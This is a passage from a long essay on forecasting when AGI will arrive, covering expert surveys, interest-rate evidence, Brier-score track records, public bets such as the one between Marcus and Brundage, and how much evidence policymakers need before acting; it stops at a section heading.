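Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, made a similar complaint about a later survey. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that the institute's summary of when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting left out the nuance in the full report. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in that question, but readers can compare the summary with the full report.

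The experts think AI could have very large effects without AGI. On average they gave a 35% chance that AI's impact would be at least comparable to agriculture's by 2040, although their answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by then. The most likely explanation is the institute's demanding definition of AGI, which AI has to meet in *every* mainly non-physical occupation. An AI system that transformed most office work but was a mediocre judge or psychotherapist wouldn't qualify.

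Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports newer results from the panel on what would follow from slow or rapid progress, but it doesn't update the date. The median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. These forecasts show how much experts think AI could matter, but not how soon they expect it.

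### What interest rates might reveal

Financial markets pool the opinions of people with far more money at stake. In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should show whether investors expect AI to transform the world soon. People have less need to save if they expect to be very rich later, and no reason to save if they expect a catastrophe to kill them. In both cases they would lend less and borrow more, so interest rates would rise.

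A standard formula in economics gives the size of the effect:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + θ × expected growth + yearly risk of catastrophe

Here θ measures how strongly people prefer steady spending to a mixture of lean and rich years. If impatience is 1%, θ is 1, growth is 2% and nobody expects a catastrophe, the rate is 3%. If everyone expected growth of 30% a year instead, the rate would be 31%.

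Even a modest chance of transformative AI should noticeably raise bond returns. Suppose savers see a 20% chance that in ten years they will be either dead or so rich that extra money means nothing to them. A bond that pays out in ten years is then useful to them in only 80% of cases, so they will pay about 20% less for it, which adds about 2.3 percentage points to its yearly return. In early 2023, long-term inflation-protected US government bonds returned less than 2% a year in total. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that markets were not expecting transformative AI, whether good or disastrous, within 30 years.

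One objection is that most bond investors had probably never considered the question, and those who had may have been too few to move one of the world's largest markets. Economists usually answer that anyone who knows better can make money by betting against the market, and that these bets correct the price. That argument is weaker here because the winnings would be worthless after a catastrophe and nearly worthless in a world of abundance. Someone betting on transformative AI profits only if other investors come to agree while money still matters.

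People who expect AGI might instead save more. A programmer who thinks AI will soon take her job has good reason to save while she still has a salary, and if enough people do this, interest rates could fall. The formula leaves this out because it treats everyone as one average person who shares in the growth.

Interest rates move for many other reasons, including inflation, government deficits and companies borrowing to build data centres. A rise of two percentage points is therefore weak evidence that investors expect AGI. Low rates are better evidence that investors don't expect a transformation soon, though investors could be wrong. Rates respond to AI's effects on growth and survival, so they would be little help in predicting a system that met a definition of AGI without quickly changing either.

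Chow, Halperin and Mazlish tested part of the theory by comparing countries and found that real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. In 2025 the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried a more direct test, looking at US bond yields around the releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. They found that long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. Under the theory, this means investors became less confident of extreme outcomes or of fast growth. Investors may have expected better models than the ones released, or other news may have moved the yields. The theory may also have the direction wrong, as the programmer's case suggests. There were too few releases to tell which explanation is right.

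### How many independent opinions there are

The table compares the most recent dates, including one from a group of volunteers who made predictions about AI in 2025. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives the group's median.

| Who gave the forecast | When | What has to happen | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
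| AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |
| Volunteers in the forecasting survey for 2025 | About the start of 2025 | AI is better than people at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| Metaculus users | March 2026 | One system meets all the conditions above | September 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
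| The same institute's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |

The volunteers and the AI researchers answered fairly similar questions at about the same time but gave dates 12 years apart. People who volunteer to forecast AI are probably more likely than most researchers to think it is about to become very important. The choice of respondents can therefore affect the forecast almost as much as the choice of question.

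Sarma and colleagues call surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power "independent" approaches, and argue that their shared movement towards earlier dates strengthens the evidence. The methods differ, but the people using them read the same news. The date on Metaculus moved by about 25 years in roughly the period when surveyed researchers moved theirs by 13, and both changes came as ChatGPT and GPT-4 arrived. Forecasters again responded to the same news in November 2026, when one METR report led the AI Futures Project and several others to reconsider their dates at once, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes.

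A formula from statistics shows how much this matters. If *n* forecasts are equally reliable and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is *r*, together they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasts. Five methods with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7. With a correlation of only 0.2, the 1,714 researchers behind the 2047 date are worth about five. Nobody has measured the real correlations, but the formula shows why a large sample gives a precise account of what researchers think without making them much more likely to be right.

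Many of these projects also share a funder. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has supported AI Impacts, Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute, and Ajeya Cotra built her 2020 model there. A funder has more influence over which questions people ask than over how they answer. Nothing suggests that Coefficient Giving tells forecasters what to say, and the dates in the table don't look coordinated. But a foundation that worries about AGI will pay for surveys about when it will arrive, and fewer people will study whether that is a useful question.

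Bond traders are the most independent of these groups, since few of them read AI forums or take grants from AI funders, but they may also know the least about AI. Independent opinions are useful only if the people who hold them know something about the subject, so low interest rates aren't enough to outweigh the views of people who build the models.

### Whether AI researchers are experts on dates

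AI researchers know what current systems can do and why they fail. But the timing of AGI also depends on how much investors will spend, how fast factories can make chips and what governments will allow, and training in machine learning gives no special insight into these. Researchers also get little practice at forecasting AGI, because nobody has yet had the kind of feedback that weather forecasters get every day on whether yesterday's forecast was right.

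Grace and colleagues make much the same point about their own respondents, whom they describe as experts in AI research with no unusual skill at forecasting. They treat the effects of wording as a sign that the answers aren't an accurate guide. Some answers already look wrong. In 2023, respondents predicted that AI would take 27 years to solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics, but it took three. When asked which jobs would be automated last, they most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, which is now among the work AI does best. They may have overestimated how difficult the work they knew best would be for AI.

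Experts' views also differ by employer. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that AI could cause explosive growth by improving itself. The AI Impacts survey probably reaches too few company researchers, so its dates are likely to be later than a complete survey of the field would give, though not necessarily later than the true dates.

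Skilled forecasters without technical knowledge are not obviously more reliable than AI experts. Todd found that superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did. Sarma and colleagues describe a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists still disagreed widely about the dangers of AI after months of discussion, so discussion between the two groups doesn't necessarily produce an answer.

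Forecasters' accuracy about AI progress in 2025 gives us little reason to trust one group's timeline over another's. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on questions about 2025 as people who expected it later. The two groups largely agreed about that year and disagreed about what would follow from it.

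## Checking track records and changes of mind

Nobody has a track record of predicting when AGI will arrive. But most people who give a date for it have also predicted smaller things, and many of those deadlines have passed.

### Scoring one forecast

A reader can score a prediction only if it names an event, a deadline and a probability. The usual method is the Brier score, which began in weather forecasting. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

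Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Saying 90% instead of 60% improves the score by 0.15 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.45 if it doesn't, so the extra confidence improves the average score only if such events happen more than 75% of the time. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who exaggerates it to 90% will score 0.25 on average, compared with 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.22 for saying 60%.

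One correct or incorrect prediction shows very little about a forecaster's skill, since a good forecaster's 60% predictions should fail four times in ten. AI forecasts also tend to succeed or fail together, because one new training method can settle several of them at once.

### Too early

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. He gave no probability, but if he was 90% sure, his Brier score for this failed prediction would be 0.81, on a scale where 0 is best and 1 is worst.

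Simon's colleagues were more cautious. Müller and Bostrom describe a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists from the early 1970s, in which fewer than one in five expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years. At a conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary in 2006, about four in five participants thought machines would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do so. People quote Simon's forecast more often than these polls, partly because it has already failed.

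In the best-known study of old AI predictions, published in 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction, which is a reason to distrust a forecast of "about 20 years" that comes without an argument. Katja Grace later traced another of their findings, that experts' dates looked much like everyone else's, to a spreadsheet error, and they agreed with her. The sample is also a poor guide to what most researchers believed, because people with no striking view about AGI rarely publish a date.

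### Too late

More recent forecasters have often made the opposite mistake. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 superforecasters and specialists. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to four AI results that later happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
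| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% has a Brier score of 0.95, and the experts' 8.6% has a score of 0.84. Both scores are worse than Simon's would be if he was 90% sure of his prediction.

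The participants were too optimistic about some technologies, expecting cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than the world got. Across all 38 questions with known answers, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple program that extended the current trend. Short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks, so the results can't show whose fears about AI are better founded.

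Experts underestimated AI in mathematics again in 2025. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, the experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help solve one, by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. A year later, OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI says it cracked one of math's grand challenges*). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

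A judge who read the terms strictly could still hesitate. Some of the panel's experts had pointed out that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute has not decided whether to pay, because it wrote its rules before AI could do such work. One expert noted that the AI had to contribute something people probably couldn't have produced without it. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, mathematicians are also checking a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. These questions matter for settling the forecast, but they don't make 10% look like a good estimate of what AI could do.

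Low forecasts can also be right. On Metaculus, 73 forecasters gave a 1% chance that an AI system would solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems by July 2025. None did, so the forecast earned an almost perfect score.

### The forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The 421 volunteers who made forecasts for 2025 predicted benchmark scores well. Epoch AI reports that their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the top score was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low for a hacking benchmark (62% against an actual 82%) and too high for a programming one (88% against 81%). They were much less accurate about revenue, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year on an annualised basis, when the total was $30.4 billion. They underestimated this growth even though they expected AGI much sooner than most researchers did.

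They also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of three dangers: 60% for hacking, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for models acting autonomously. OpenAI raised all three. Their average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% each time, but three questions are too few to judge their accuracy with much confidence.

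Ajeya Cotra came third in that contest, despite expecting only about $17 billion in revenue. In January 2026 she published ten predictions on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. She gave five of them about an 80% chance and five harder ones about 20%. By her August review, *Hurtling through 2026*, AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved every problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad, both of which she had thought likely. It had not organised a wedding for 100 guests, which she had thought it unlikely to do. She judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected.

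One of the tasks Cotra thought AI was unlikely to do was write, from scratch, a publishable paper for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue. AI had proved new theorems, but several people told her that it couldn't explain them well enough to write the paper. She called the result ambiguous but considered the task beaten "in spirit". If four of her likely predictions come true by December 31 and none of the unlikely ones do, her average score will be 0.10, or 0.16 if a judge also counts the paper. She also warns that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and AI is better at such tasks.

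In April and May, experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that the longest 80% time horizon would be about 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. The institute notes that METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview was already close to that before the survey closed.

### Optimists and sceptics under the same rule

Well-known people rarely give probabilities. The table gives two scores for some of their predictions, one assuming they meant 60% and one assuming they meant 90%.

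| Prediction | What happened | Score at 60% | Score at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2024: AI smarter than any one human around the end of 2025 | It didn't happen | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Marcus, 2024: Musk's prediction will fail | It failed | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Hassabis, January 2025: DeepMind and its partners will solve a Millennium problem within 18 months | OpenAI solved one about two months after the deadline | 0.36 | 0.81 |
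| Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, 2022: at most one of seven AI milestones by the start of 2026 | AI reached at least two, on an ordinary reading: Olympiad gold and over 90% on MATH | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Martin Bridson of the Clay Institute, June 2025: AI is "very far away" from saying anything serious about the Millennium problems | AI solved one within about 15 months | None, as he gave no date | None |

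Marcus's *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* is the source for Musk's forecast and the first reply to it. Barnett and Besiroglu had offered a bet at even odds to people with short timelines. Before the Olympiad result, traders on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* already gave them only an 8% chance of winning.

Five predictions are too few to rank anyone, but they show two problems with scoring. Hassabis was nearly right about the date and wrong mostly about which company would do it, yet he gets the same score as Musk. Forecasters can avoid this by giving probabilities for several dates, so that a near miss is penalised less than a large one. Bridson was further from the truth than Hassabis but gets no score, because a sceptic's "very far away" is as hard to check as an executive's "soon".

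Grading forecasts also takes judgment. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*, which assesses former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, sets a good example by including the best argument against one of its own grades. It also lists Musk as expecting AGI by the end of 2026. That deadline is less than four weeks away, and since he already says superintelligence is here, he is unlikely to concede that he was wrong.

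### What a bet reveals

Forum writers often answer a confident claim by offering a bet. In the comments on Cotra's predictions for 2026, one person offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. To bet, both people have to agree on terms and odds, and whoever is wrong pays.

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) is a good example of a carefully drafted bet. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year. The terms measure growth from the peak so that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. They also specify the official data series and how to handle a close result, and they exclude AI systems from the population.

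MacAskill risks $10,000 to win $40,000, so he profits on average if his chance of winning is above 20%, and Moll profits on average if it is below. The bet therefore shows whether each man probably puts that chance above or below 20%, but not how far above or below. It also isn't quite fair to MacAskill, because an extra dollar would matter less after explosive growth. If it mattered half as much, his chance of winning would have to be above 33% to make the bet worth taking. The terms adjust the payment for inflation, but that doesn't fix this problem.

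The problem is worse for bets on catastrophe, since nobody can collect after human extinction. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a bet with a man who thought AGI was at most five years away and about 90% likely to end in doom. In such bets, the optimist can pay first, and the pessimist can repay more if everyone survives. But that is a loan at a high interest rate, and the optimist has to trust that someone who expects the world to end will keep enough money to repay it.

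A rich person's response to a bet is weak evidence of their beliefs if the stake is small relative to their wealth. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged Elon Musk to bet on his forecast of AGI by 2029. In 2024, an investor proposed raising the stake in a newer challenge from Marcus to $10 million. Musk took up neither offer, but even $10 million is so little to him that we can infer little about his beliefs from his silence.

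Vague terms are a more common obstacle. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, the two bettors admit that a crash was hard to define. They settled on meeting at least two of three criteria based on the revenue of prominent AI companies. One bettor put the chance of a crash at about 25%, and the other at about 4%, mostly from accidents such as fraud. Both expected slower progress than "AGI 2027" implies. Writing the terms showed that they disagreed much more about the market than about the technology.

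### Marcus, Brundage and the ten tasks

The best-known bet on AGI dates from December 30, 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wins if AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027:

- follow a new film and explain its plot and characters
- do the same for a new novel
- write accurate obituaries and short biographies of *New York Times* quality
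- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't an expert
- write Pulitzer-calibre books
- write Oscar-calibre screenplays
- make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries
- translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

The books, screenplays and discoveries must involve little or no human help. A panel of judges decides whether AI has done each task, and can count a task as done even if nobody has tried it, provided AI could do it with roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work.

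If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to one that Brundage chooses. Those odds make sense for Brundage only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 91%. But both men have promised to donate their own stakes whatever happens, so the result changes only who picks the charity, and their reputations are the larger stake.

In early 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. The bet has almost 13 months left, and Brundage's position has clearly improved since that forecast. AI has learned unfamiliar games and produced enormous computer-checked proofs, though the bet's translation task requires success on all 20 papers. The Riemann proof might persuade some judges on the bet's discovery task, but Alpöge directed that work, and mathematics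 may not count as science.

Brundage can miss only two tasks, so he needs at least one of the book, the screenplay and the discovery. If he gets exactly one, he also needs all seven of the other tasks. Even if AI had an independent 95% chance at each of those seven, it would have only a 70% chance of managing them all. In August, Cotra still thought AI's writing was poor. Brundage could well win, but 91% looks too high.

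Marcus and Brundage agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, but not that seven would be evidence against it. A commenter objected that very few people can do the three hardest tasks. A win for Marcus would therefore be weaker evidence about AGI than a win for Brundage.

### Corrections and moving goalposts

After publishing their bet, Marcus and Brundage changed the proof task because the mathematician Daniel Litt had raised concerns about its structure. They limited it to proofs that rely on results already in, or close to, existing computer-readable libraries. This made the task easier, which helps Brundage, but both men agreed to the change long before the deadline. The change was a correction, because the fault would have mattered whoever was winning.

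People move the goalposts when they discover a fault in a test only after seeing a result they don't like. To distinguish this from a fair complaint, it helps to ask whether they mentioned the fault beforehand and whether the result has changed their estimate of the probability that AGI is near. Even a sceptic with a fair complaint about a test that an AI has passed should usually raise that estimate a little.

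François Chollet's position on ARC-AGI-3 holds up on the first question. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* claimed more in its headline than he did, because ARC Prize had warned at the launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. But Chollet had also said that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI. Scores then rose very quickly, even on the standard harness, so he is committed to counting that rise as real progress.

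Claims that a warning sign has appeared need the same check. After the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky wrote that people had named this result in advance as the canary for dangerously advanced AI. Understanding AI traces the result's fame to a thought experiment in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI turns the solar system into computing hardware to prove the hypothesis. The thought experiment shows a machine pursuing a harmless goal by terrible means. It isn't a prediction that any machine able to prove the hypothesis will be dangerous, so it supports Yudkowsky's claim less than a written forecast would.

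Optimists can move the goalposts by weakening the definition of AGI, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse people who say it has arrived of doing so. Marcus has at least been consistent. AGI Society reports that he answered Huang's announcement in September 2026 with the ten tasks he had agreed to in 2024.

### How people should change their minds

Forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. If someone gives AGI by 2030 a 30% chance but expects, on average, to raise that to 40% after seeing next year's models, they should say 40% now. A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that a forecaster is learning too slowly, while a single large revision may be a reasonable response to a surprise.

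Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that many of the people who shortened their timelines after METR's report on Anthropic had been learning too slowly.

Most experts change their views far less. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters twice, nine months apart, how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer. The second survey closed in May 2026, before most of the year's mathematical proofs.

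### Agreeing beforehand

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *About FRI* lists the method among its tools for debates about AI. The institute's main attempt, published in 2024, brought together 22 people and asked about extinction and similar catastrophes, not the date of AGI. The worried group, all specialists, gave AI a 20% chance of causing such a catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave it a 0.12% chance.

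Neither group moved much towards the other, though the participants came to understand their disagreement better. They then looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring their views closer. One of the best would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of 20. The groups were much closer on the chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity within a thousand years, which they put at 30% and 40%.

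In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint text with members of the AI Futures Project. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did, which is close to the opposite of what the AI Futures Project's "AI 2027" predicts. Even so, the two sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until much stronger systems existed, and that those systems would not be normal if they came soon. They also agreed that strong AGI might not arrive this decade and that governments should watch for a secret, rapid acceleration of AI research. They disagreed about how likely such an acceleration was and how soon it might come.

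Both sides also expected AI to saturate most existing benchmarks soon, while perhaps still failing at everyday tasks. High scores on those benchmarks in 2026 are therefore poor evidence of which side is right. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed is more useful, because AI 2027 depends on that kind of acceleration and the rival essay gives much less reason to expect it.

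## Deciding how much evidence is enough to act

Governments and companies have to make decisions before Narayanan, Kapoor and the AI Futures Project settle their argument, and many of those decisions need much less evidence than settling it would. A doctor who suspects bacterial meningitis starts antibiotics before the test results arrive, because the drugs are cheap and fairly safe, and the disease can kill within a day. She can do this without concluding that the patient has meningitis, but she would want much better evidence before a drastic treatment such as amputating a leg.

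Whether to believe a claim depends only on the evidence for it, but whether to act on it also depends on the action's downsides, how much harm the action would prevent and how easily someone could undo it. People arguing about AGI often confuse these two questions. A sceptic may show that AGI by 2030 is unlikely and conclude that nobody needs to prepare for it. A worried person may show that being unprepared would be terrible and talk as if that made AGI more likely.

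### What preparation costs and prevents

Suppose that preparing for AGI takes 1 unit of resources and that being unprepared when it arrives loses 20. If preparation prevents the whole loss, it saves more than it uses, on average, whenever the probability of AGI is above 1/20, or 5%. The 20-unit loss has to be an average over all the ways AGI might arrive, including those in which nothing goes wrong.

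The sceptic and the optimist who started from different histories gave AGI within five years a 7% and a 29% chance. Both figures are above 5%, so both people should prepare, even though one thinks AGI is four times as likely as the other does. They may disagree again if preparation costs more or works less well:

lowest probability worth acting on = cost / (loss × share of the loss prevented)

| Preparation | Cost | Share of the loss prevented | Pays above |
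|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and effective | 1 | 100% | 5% |
| Cheap, half effective | 1 | 50% | 10% |
| Costly, effective | 5 | 100% | 25% |
| Costly, half effective | 5 | 50% | 50% |
| Costly, mostly ineffective | 5 | 20% | Never |
| Cheap and effective, but does 3 units of harm if AGI doesn't come | 1 | 100% | 17% |

Forecasters usually supply only the probability, but whether to act depends just as much on the other numbers. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that telling an official an event has a 20% chance doesn't help her judge whether a particular policy would change that chance. They want forecasts that compare what would happen under different policies.

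Preparation can also make the danger more likely. Predictions of early AGI attract money and talent, which may bring it sooner. Suppose a government programme costs 1 and cuts the loss AGI would cause from 20 to 10, but starts a race that raises the probability of AGI from 10% to 15%. The expected loss is 2 without the programme (10% of 20) and 2.5 with it (15% of 10, plus the programme's cost of 1), so the government would do better to do nothing.

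People who want to prepare for early AGI often argue that preparing too much does less harm than preparing too little. If AGI comes in the early 2030s, unprepared governments could face dangerous systems without safeguards. If it comes in 2050, governments that prepared will have built expertise and testing capacity early, and both are useful anyway. Sarma and colleagues also give the case against this. Badly designed rules can favour large companies over start-ups, block defensive uses of AI and discourage research. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted. The argument can also justify almost any spending. If someone raises the loss in the example from 20 to 20 million, preparation is worthwhile at any probability above 0.000005%. At probabilities that small, an opponent can usually claim that the precaution itself has a tiny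 chance of causing a catastrophe.

### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If they act early on limited evidence, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, they may leave society unprepared or act too late to prevent harm.

We can add waiting to the example. Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of arriving, preparation costs 1 and prevents the entire loss of 20, and a clear sign appears only if AGI is coming. A government that waits loses nothing if AGI doesn't come. If AGI does come, the government spends 1 on preparation if it sees the sign in time and loses 20 if it doesn't. If it has a 90% chance of seeing the sign in time when AGI is coming, its average loss from waiting is 0.58, compared with 1 for preparing now. If that chance is only 50%, the average loss is 2.1. Waiting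 is better only if the chance is at least 79%.

Anyone who says "let's wait for better evidence" should be able to say what that evidence would be and how long preparation would take once it appeared. Even a labour ministry, which can watch employment figures, can't leave all its preparation until jobs disappear. Sarma and colleagues point out that unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years of legislation and administrative work.

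The Finnish critic on the Effective Altruism Forum who demanded extraordinary evidence thinks the dilemma is an excuse for weak evidence. The critic objects that the report refers to "imminent AI advancements" and "impending risk" in the same passage that acknowledges the evidence is limited. The criticism of the wording is fair, because people disagree about whether the risk is impending. It is less persuasive against the dilemma itself, which includes the downside of acting too early and doesn't require believing that AGI is near.

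The critic also accepts some action on weak evidence. Finland has a policy called *huoltovarmuus*, or security of supply, which is meant to keep society's essential functions going through unforeseen crises. The critic is happy to include hypothetical AI threats in that planning because it costs little, but wants much better evidence before governments take drastic measures aimed specifically at AI. This matches the reasoning in the table, so the critic's real disagreement with the report may be about which measures count as drastic.

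### When the probabilities are unreliable

In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity are too unreliable to inform policy. Forecasters have no similar past events or well-tested theory to base such estimates on, so they must rely on personal judgement, and nobody has a track record of judging this kind of event. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could be expected to accept, and that a forecaster's hunch is not such a reason.

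Their subject is extinction, which is harder to forecast than AGI because the forecaster also has to predict what AGI would do. But AGI forecasts have a milder version of the same problem.

How much disagreement about the risk matters depends on the policy. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the worried group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Both groups should support a policy that is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.1%, and both should oppose one that is worthwhile only if the risk is above 50%. If the threshold is 5%, the worried group should support the policy and the sceptics should oppose it. Many of the most disputed proposals, such as licensing AI developers or pausing development, probably have thresholds between the two groups' estimates.

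One researcher has defended Narayanan and Kapoor's caution, despite worrying much more than they do about AI catastrophe. Courts exclude rumours, even though some are true, because biased people would exploit looser rules. The researcher argues that science has strict rules for similar reasons, and that governments that stopped relying on science would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write thoughtful AI laws. But strict rules slow science down. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change came out 94 years later. The researcher hopes that scientists can reach a consensus on AI much faster, because there are now so many real systems to test.

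### Policies that produce evidence

Governments can also help produce better evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that anyone who wants AI policy to be based on evidence should first support rules that help people find and study the risks. Its 15 proposed goals include registering powerful models, having outsiders assess them, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

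The tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s called for more evidence as a way to delay regulation. This history is a good reason to ask what people who demand more evidence are doing to help produce it, but it doesn't show that any particular sceptic is trying to cause delay.

The waiting example gives a rough idea of what such rules could be worth. When a warning had only a 50% chance of coming in time, the government's best choice was to prepare immediately, at a cost of 1. If reporting rules raised that chance to 90%, the government could wait instead, at an average cost of 0.58, so the rules would be worth up to 0.42. They would be worth less if they produced false alarms or officials ignored the warnings.

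Officials may well ignore AI milestones. Sarma and colleagues note that AI has passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks that were meant to stay difficult for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. New evidence can also be ambiguous, as METR found when it examined Anthropic's internal data. But independent testing and incident reports would be useful even if AGI were decades away, so they are easier to justify than most measures whose value depends on when AGI arrives.

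### Plans for more than one future

RAND advises decision-makers to prepare for several possible futures rather than look for the right date. Defence planners do the same when they work out how to respond to a Chinese attack on Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. For AI, Sarma and colleagues would begin with measures that are useful whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050, such as hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test models. Other policies make sense only under one assumption about the date. Strict safety rules that take effect soon assume early AGI, while waiting to see how workers adjust assumes that it will come later. Sarma and colleagues ask decision-makers to state such assumptions openly and revisit them as evidence arrives.

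Some choices are hard to hedge, though. A writer who works on AI governance argues that someone who expects AGI within a few years might do best to enter state politics now, while someone who expects it in 30 years might do better to spend a decade building expertise. A compromise between the two careers could work badly in both cases. Sarma and colleagues concede a similar problem with their own proposals, many of which would come too late under the shortest credible timelines. Rachel Steratore, one of those colleagues, says in Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) that now is the time to prepare.

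They also recommend triggers, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own, that would make planners reconsider a long timeline. But they warn against tying these triggers to a fixed, automatic response. The right threshold is hard to choose in advance, people argue about whether AI has crossed it, and the best response depends on circumstances that nobody can foresee.

That is sensible, but officials can easily ignore a trigger that only commits them to reconsidering. A government could instead require a named official to publish a decision, with reasons, within 60 days of the trigger. The trigger should include a success rate, because a model that completes one long project in 20 attempts is far less reliable than one that completes 16.

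### Anthropic's threshold

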